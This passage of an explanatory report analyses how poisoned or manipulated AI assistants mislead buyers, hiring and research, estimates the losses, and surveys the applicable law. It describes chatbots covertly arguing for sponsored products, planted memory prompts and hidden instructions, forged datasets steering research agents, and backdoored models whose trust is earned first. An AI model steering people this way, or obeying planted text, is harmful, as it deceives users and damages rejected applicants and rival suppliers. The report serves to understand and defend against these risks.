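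| How the system promoted the sponsored books | Share who chose one |
|---|---|
| Search engine ranked them higher | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot argued for them | 61.2% |
| Chatbot argued for them, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot argued for them and hid its intention | 40.7% |

Chance would give 20%. Argument affected these readers, but position hardly did, although it strongly affected the shopping agents that Allouah and colleagues tested. The labels made no statistically significant difference. Hiding the intention made the chatbot less persuasive but also harder to catch, since only 14.6% of those readers noticed any bias. People choosing a free book have little reason to check the advice. A firm about to spend $2 million should be more careful, although the person buying for it isn't spending their own money.

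Wrong advice also misleads people on questions that have a right answer. Shaw and Nave, in *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles and an optional chatbot, and secretly varied whether it was right. In one experiment with 359 people, those who consulted it followed wrong advice 79.8% of the time, according to Futurism's *Just Giving Up*. That figure overstates the harm, because many of them would have got the puzzle wrong anyway. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that people got about 46% of the puzzles right on their own and 31% with a faulty chatbot, a net loss of 15 correct answers in every 100. Their confidence rose even when the chatbot was wrong about half the time, according to Wharton Executive Education (2026).

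The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a later experiment with a chatbot that was usually wrong. People's accuracy fell from 27% to 9%, and paying them for correct answers raised it only to 16%.

Expertise gives more protection against wrong suggestions, but not enough. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on clinical reasoning, describes an older study in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. With a wrong suggestion, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. People would likewise come to trust a model with a backdoor after seeing it give correct answers.

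Other research found much less deference. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the American public with people from the US Military Academy at West Point. Participants switched to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they switched to wrong advice. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found people relying too much on automated advice and four that did not. All four tested experts on tasks like those in their jobs, while five of the nine used online workers with no stake in the result.

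So the laboratory figures probably overstate how often experienced buyers follow bad advice, though the radiologists' example suggests they sometimes do. It may also matter that the participants in *What is Human in Judgment?* gave their own answer before they saw the advice. A firm could copy this by having buyers write down a preference before they open the assistant. It should also make disagreement easy to record. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a trial in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

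### Estimating the loss

A rough estimate needs only three numbers:

loss = decisions made before discovery × share changed × loss per changed decision

Suppose the manufacturer makes 40 small purchases a month with the assistant's help and discovers the poison after three months. If the poison changed 15% of the purchases, and each change cost $20,000, the firm has lost

40 × 3 × 0.15 × $20,000 = $360,000

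The 15% is an assumption, but it matches the net drop in correct answers that a faulty chatbot caused in the puzzle experiments.

Now suppose the poison affects only one contract, with a 50% chance of steering the firm into a $2 million loss:

1 × 0.50 × $2,000,000 = $1,000,000

The contract is nearly three times as costly on average, and it needs a different defence. The small purchases lose $120,000 a month, so they would take more than eight months to cost as much as the contract. Discovering the poison after one month instead of three saves $240,000 on the small purchases, but discovering it after the contract is signed saves very little. It therefore makes sense to track the results of small purchases as they come in, and to do the expensive checks on a large one before anybody signs.

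The averages also don't show the difference in risk. If the small decisions go wrong independently, about 18 of the 120 will change, usually between 10 and 26, for a loss of $200,000 to $520,000. On the contract, the firm loses either nothing or $2 million. A firm that could not survive a $2 million loss should worry about the contract more than the average loss suggests.

The share changed is the least certain of the three numbers. It can be split in two:

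share changed = share of answers steered × share of steered answers that change the decision

How people act on the answers can matter as much as the attack itself. If the poison steers 30% of the answers, and half of those change what the buyer does, then 15% of all answers change what the buyer does. If 80% of the steered answers change what the buyer does, the loss on the small purchases rises to $576,000. If only 9% do, it falls to about $65,000.

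### One source, many wrong decisions

Organisations normally make different mistakes, which protects the people they judge. Suppose a good applicant applies to ten employers, and each has a 20% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the applicant is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If all ten always follow the same poisoned model, they make the same mistake together, so the chance is 20%.

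Models already have shared preferences that nobody planted. *BiasLab* (2026) found that the models it tested uniformly favoured AI-assisted hiring. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu and Li, 2025) found that language models prefer résumés they generated themselves to those written by people or other models, even when the quality is the same. These findings show how, even without poisoning, one model's preference can become a hiring rule at every firm that uses it.

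A widely read document can have the same effect without any change to the model. Gyevnár and colleagues compare their forged datasets with the campaign of the tobacco company Brown & Williamson, which wrote in an internal memo, "Doubt is our product". Companies that ran such campaigns had to pay for research and ghostwriters and recruit scientists to sign the papers. Someone who forges a dataset pays for none of this, because honest researchers do the work. If 20 research teams put the question to their agents, the success rate in the laboratory implies that about ten would report the same false result. Their reports would look like ten independent confirmations, though all of them came from one upload.

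Wide reach does make discovery more likely. If each affected organisation has a 1% chance per year of noticing the poison, independently of the others, then

P(somebody notices) = 1 − 0.99ⁿ

If each organisation independently has a 1% chance of noticing the poisoning in a given year, the chance that at least one of 200 will notice is about 87%. The others benefit only if an organisation that notices tells them.

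When the purchasing manager leaves B's bad quarter out of his report, the damage stays inside one firm, and he may be the only person who knows about the omission. If B then delivers late, it will look like bad luck, and nobody will learn how well C would have done. Selective reporting by an insider probably does far less harm in total than a poisoned model could, but it may continue for the manager's whole career.

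### Repair, and who pays

| Type | Organisations reached | How long it lasts | Repair | Who can be blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning | Every user of the model, or one firm if it poisoned its own fine-tuning data | Until the developer retrains or repairs the model | Retraining, or a change of model | Rarely the author, sometimes the developer |
| Forgery | All that retrieve the document | Until someone deletes it and its copies | Deleting the document | The author, if anyone can trace them |
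| Repetition | All whose searches return the copies | Often years, because some copies survive | Excluding every copy | Site owners, who may be hidden |
| Selection and framing | Usually one | Possibly for good | Recovering the missing records | The author, if they had a duty to disclose |
| Planted instruction | One user for a memory, many for a web page | One answer, or until someone deletes the note | Clearing the memory or removing the text | Often the company that the text promotes |
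| Falsified measurement | Usually one, or many for a public data feed | Until someone compares a second record | Correcting the data | Whoever had access, if the logs survive |

The repairs in the table only stop new damage. Deleting a forged document takes minutes, but it doesn't undo the 120 purchases made while the document was in the collection. The forgery changed 18 of them, but nobody knows which, so the firm has to reopen all 120. At three hours each, that takes 360 hours, or nine working weeks. If the firm kept the documents behind each answer, it can instead run the 120 questions again without the forgery and reopen only the purchases for which the recommendation changes. This shortcut doesn't work for a poisoned model unless the firm has a clean version to compare it with.

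After deleting a false note from an assistant's memory, a firm would also need old records to find out who else clicked the link that planted it. The search queries Microsoft published for this purpose reach back 30 days at most, so they would miss a click from three months earlier.

Blame is harder to assign than the table may suggest. Forged praise for B suggests that B planted it, but a rival could have planted it clumsily to discredit B. Several parties can also share responsibility. Microsoft warns that an assistant that has learned to trust a company's website may also trust comments that strangers post there. The company would then have unknowingly helped an attacker.

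**Losses to outsiders.** The loss formula includes only the deciding organisation's losses. If B and C are equally good, an order steered to B costs the manufacturer nothing, but C loses all the profit it would have made. Similarly, the employer in the hiring experiment would have got a qualified person either way, so the rejected candidates would have borne nearly all of the loss. In the book experiment, readers persuaded by the chatbot were about as likely as the others to keep their book when Salvi and colleagues offered them $1 instead. When they learned about the sponsorship, the share who kept it fell by only about five percentage points.

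The organisation has the records but may have lost nothing, which weakens its incentive to look for poisoned data. A rejected applicant or losing bidder has good reason to investigate, but cannot see the documents, the prompt or the assistant's answer, and may not even know that an assistant was involved.

### Losses, attempts and demonstrations

Public evidence of actual losses is thin, and the clearest cases are older than today's assistants.

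| Type | Documented loss | Documented attempt | Laboratory demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training poisoning | Microsoft's withdrawal of Tay | Nightshade and Poison Fountain | Yes |
| Forgery | The brief market fall after the false tweet of 2013 | A journalist's test on live chatbots | Yes |
| Repetition | No measured loss | The Pravda network | Little that isolates the number of copies |
| Selection and framing | No measured loss through an AI system | Pages rewritten for AI answers | Yes |
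| Planted instruction | No measured loss from promotional prompts | Memory prompts and hidden text in manuscripts | Yes |
| Falsified measurement | Traders' losses to false orders | The handcart of phones in Berlin | Yes |

In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) calls poisoning a "high-impact, low-frequency" risk. He sorted 133 incidents from a public database, all reported between May and November 2025, into nine kinds of threat. Misuse accounted for 81, unreliable outputs for 36 and supply-chain weaknesses for seven. The other six kinds, including poisoning, accounted for the remaining nine incidents, so poisoning made up at most 7% of the total.

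This count is a poor measure of poisoning in the broad sense. Huwyler limits the term to training data and models, and classifies prompt injection as misuse. A database of reported incidents also omits those nobody noticed, and he suspects that organisations don't disclose many internal failures. An insider's selection would almost never appear in it. But these gaps don't show that unreported losses are large, and the low count could also mean that attackers have easier ways to make money.

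### What the law covers

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act, as published on the European Commission's website, requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, this includes measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on training data, which the article calls data poisoning. The same clause covers attacks on pre-trained components and inputs designed to make a model err, so it could also apply to a forged document, though the article would not call that poisoning. The article places this duty on the system's provider and does not punish the attacker.

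It would not cover large parts of B's case. A system that screens job applicants is high-risk, but choosing suppliers is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses. A purchasing manager who writes a slanted report is hardly an unauthorised third party, since writing such reports is his job.

The duty also does not apply yet. It was due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed it. The new date for systems used in employment, credit assessment, education and similar areas is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For high-risk systems inside regulated products, such as medical devices, it is 2 August 2028. The delay does not affect the Act's prohibitions or its duties for general-purpose models, according to *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* by the law firm Steptoe.

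In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. It bans fake reviews and paying for reviews on the condition that they are favourable or unfavourable. It also bans a business from implying that its website shows most or all of its reviews while suppressing negative ones, as B did under the heading "All customer reviews". The rule less clearly prohibits copying one genuine review onto nine other sites, and a manufacturer's opinion of its supplier might not count as a consumer review.

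Fraud law reaches further because it does not depend on the kind of document. It generally requires an intention to deceive and a falsehood that matters to the decision. A misleading half-truth can be enough, as can silence from someone with a duty to speak. B's forged audit report is an easy case. B's selective brochure probably is not fraud, but an incomplete answer to a tender that asked bidders to list every late delivery might be. A losing bidder would find it hard to prove what B intended and that the forgery changed the result.

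Markets have stricter rules. US law prohibits false statements meant to deceive investors, so an invented report of a chief executive's arrest could be illegal whether people or trading programs act on it. The law also bans spoofing, which is placing orders while intending to cancel them. Spoofed orders are real entries in the exchange's records, so the law here already treats some accurate data as deception.

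The legal status of promotional memory prompts is much less certain. Microsoft says that companies add them without users' clear awareness or informed consent, but does not say whether they are illegal. A regulator could argue that a button labelled as a summary deceives people if it also changes what their assistant remembers. The company could reply that anyone can read the prompt by hovering over the link, and that a request to "remember us as a trusted source" makes no factual claim. The regulator's argument is stronger when the button hides a complete sales pitch, or when the company gives health or financial advice, because users then have more to lose from a recommendation they believe is neutral.
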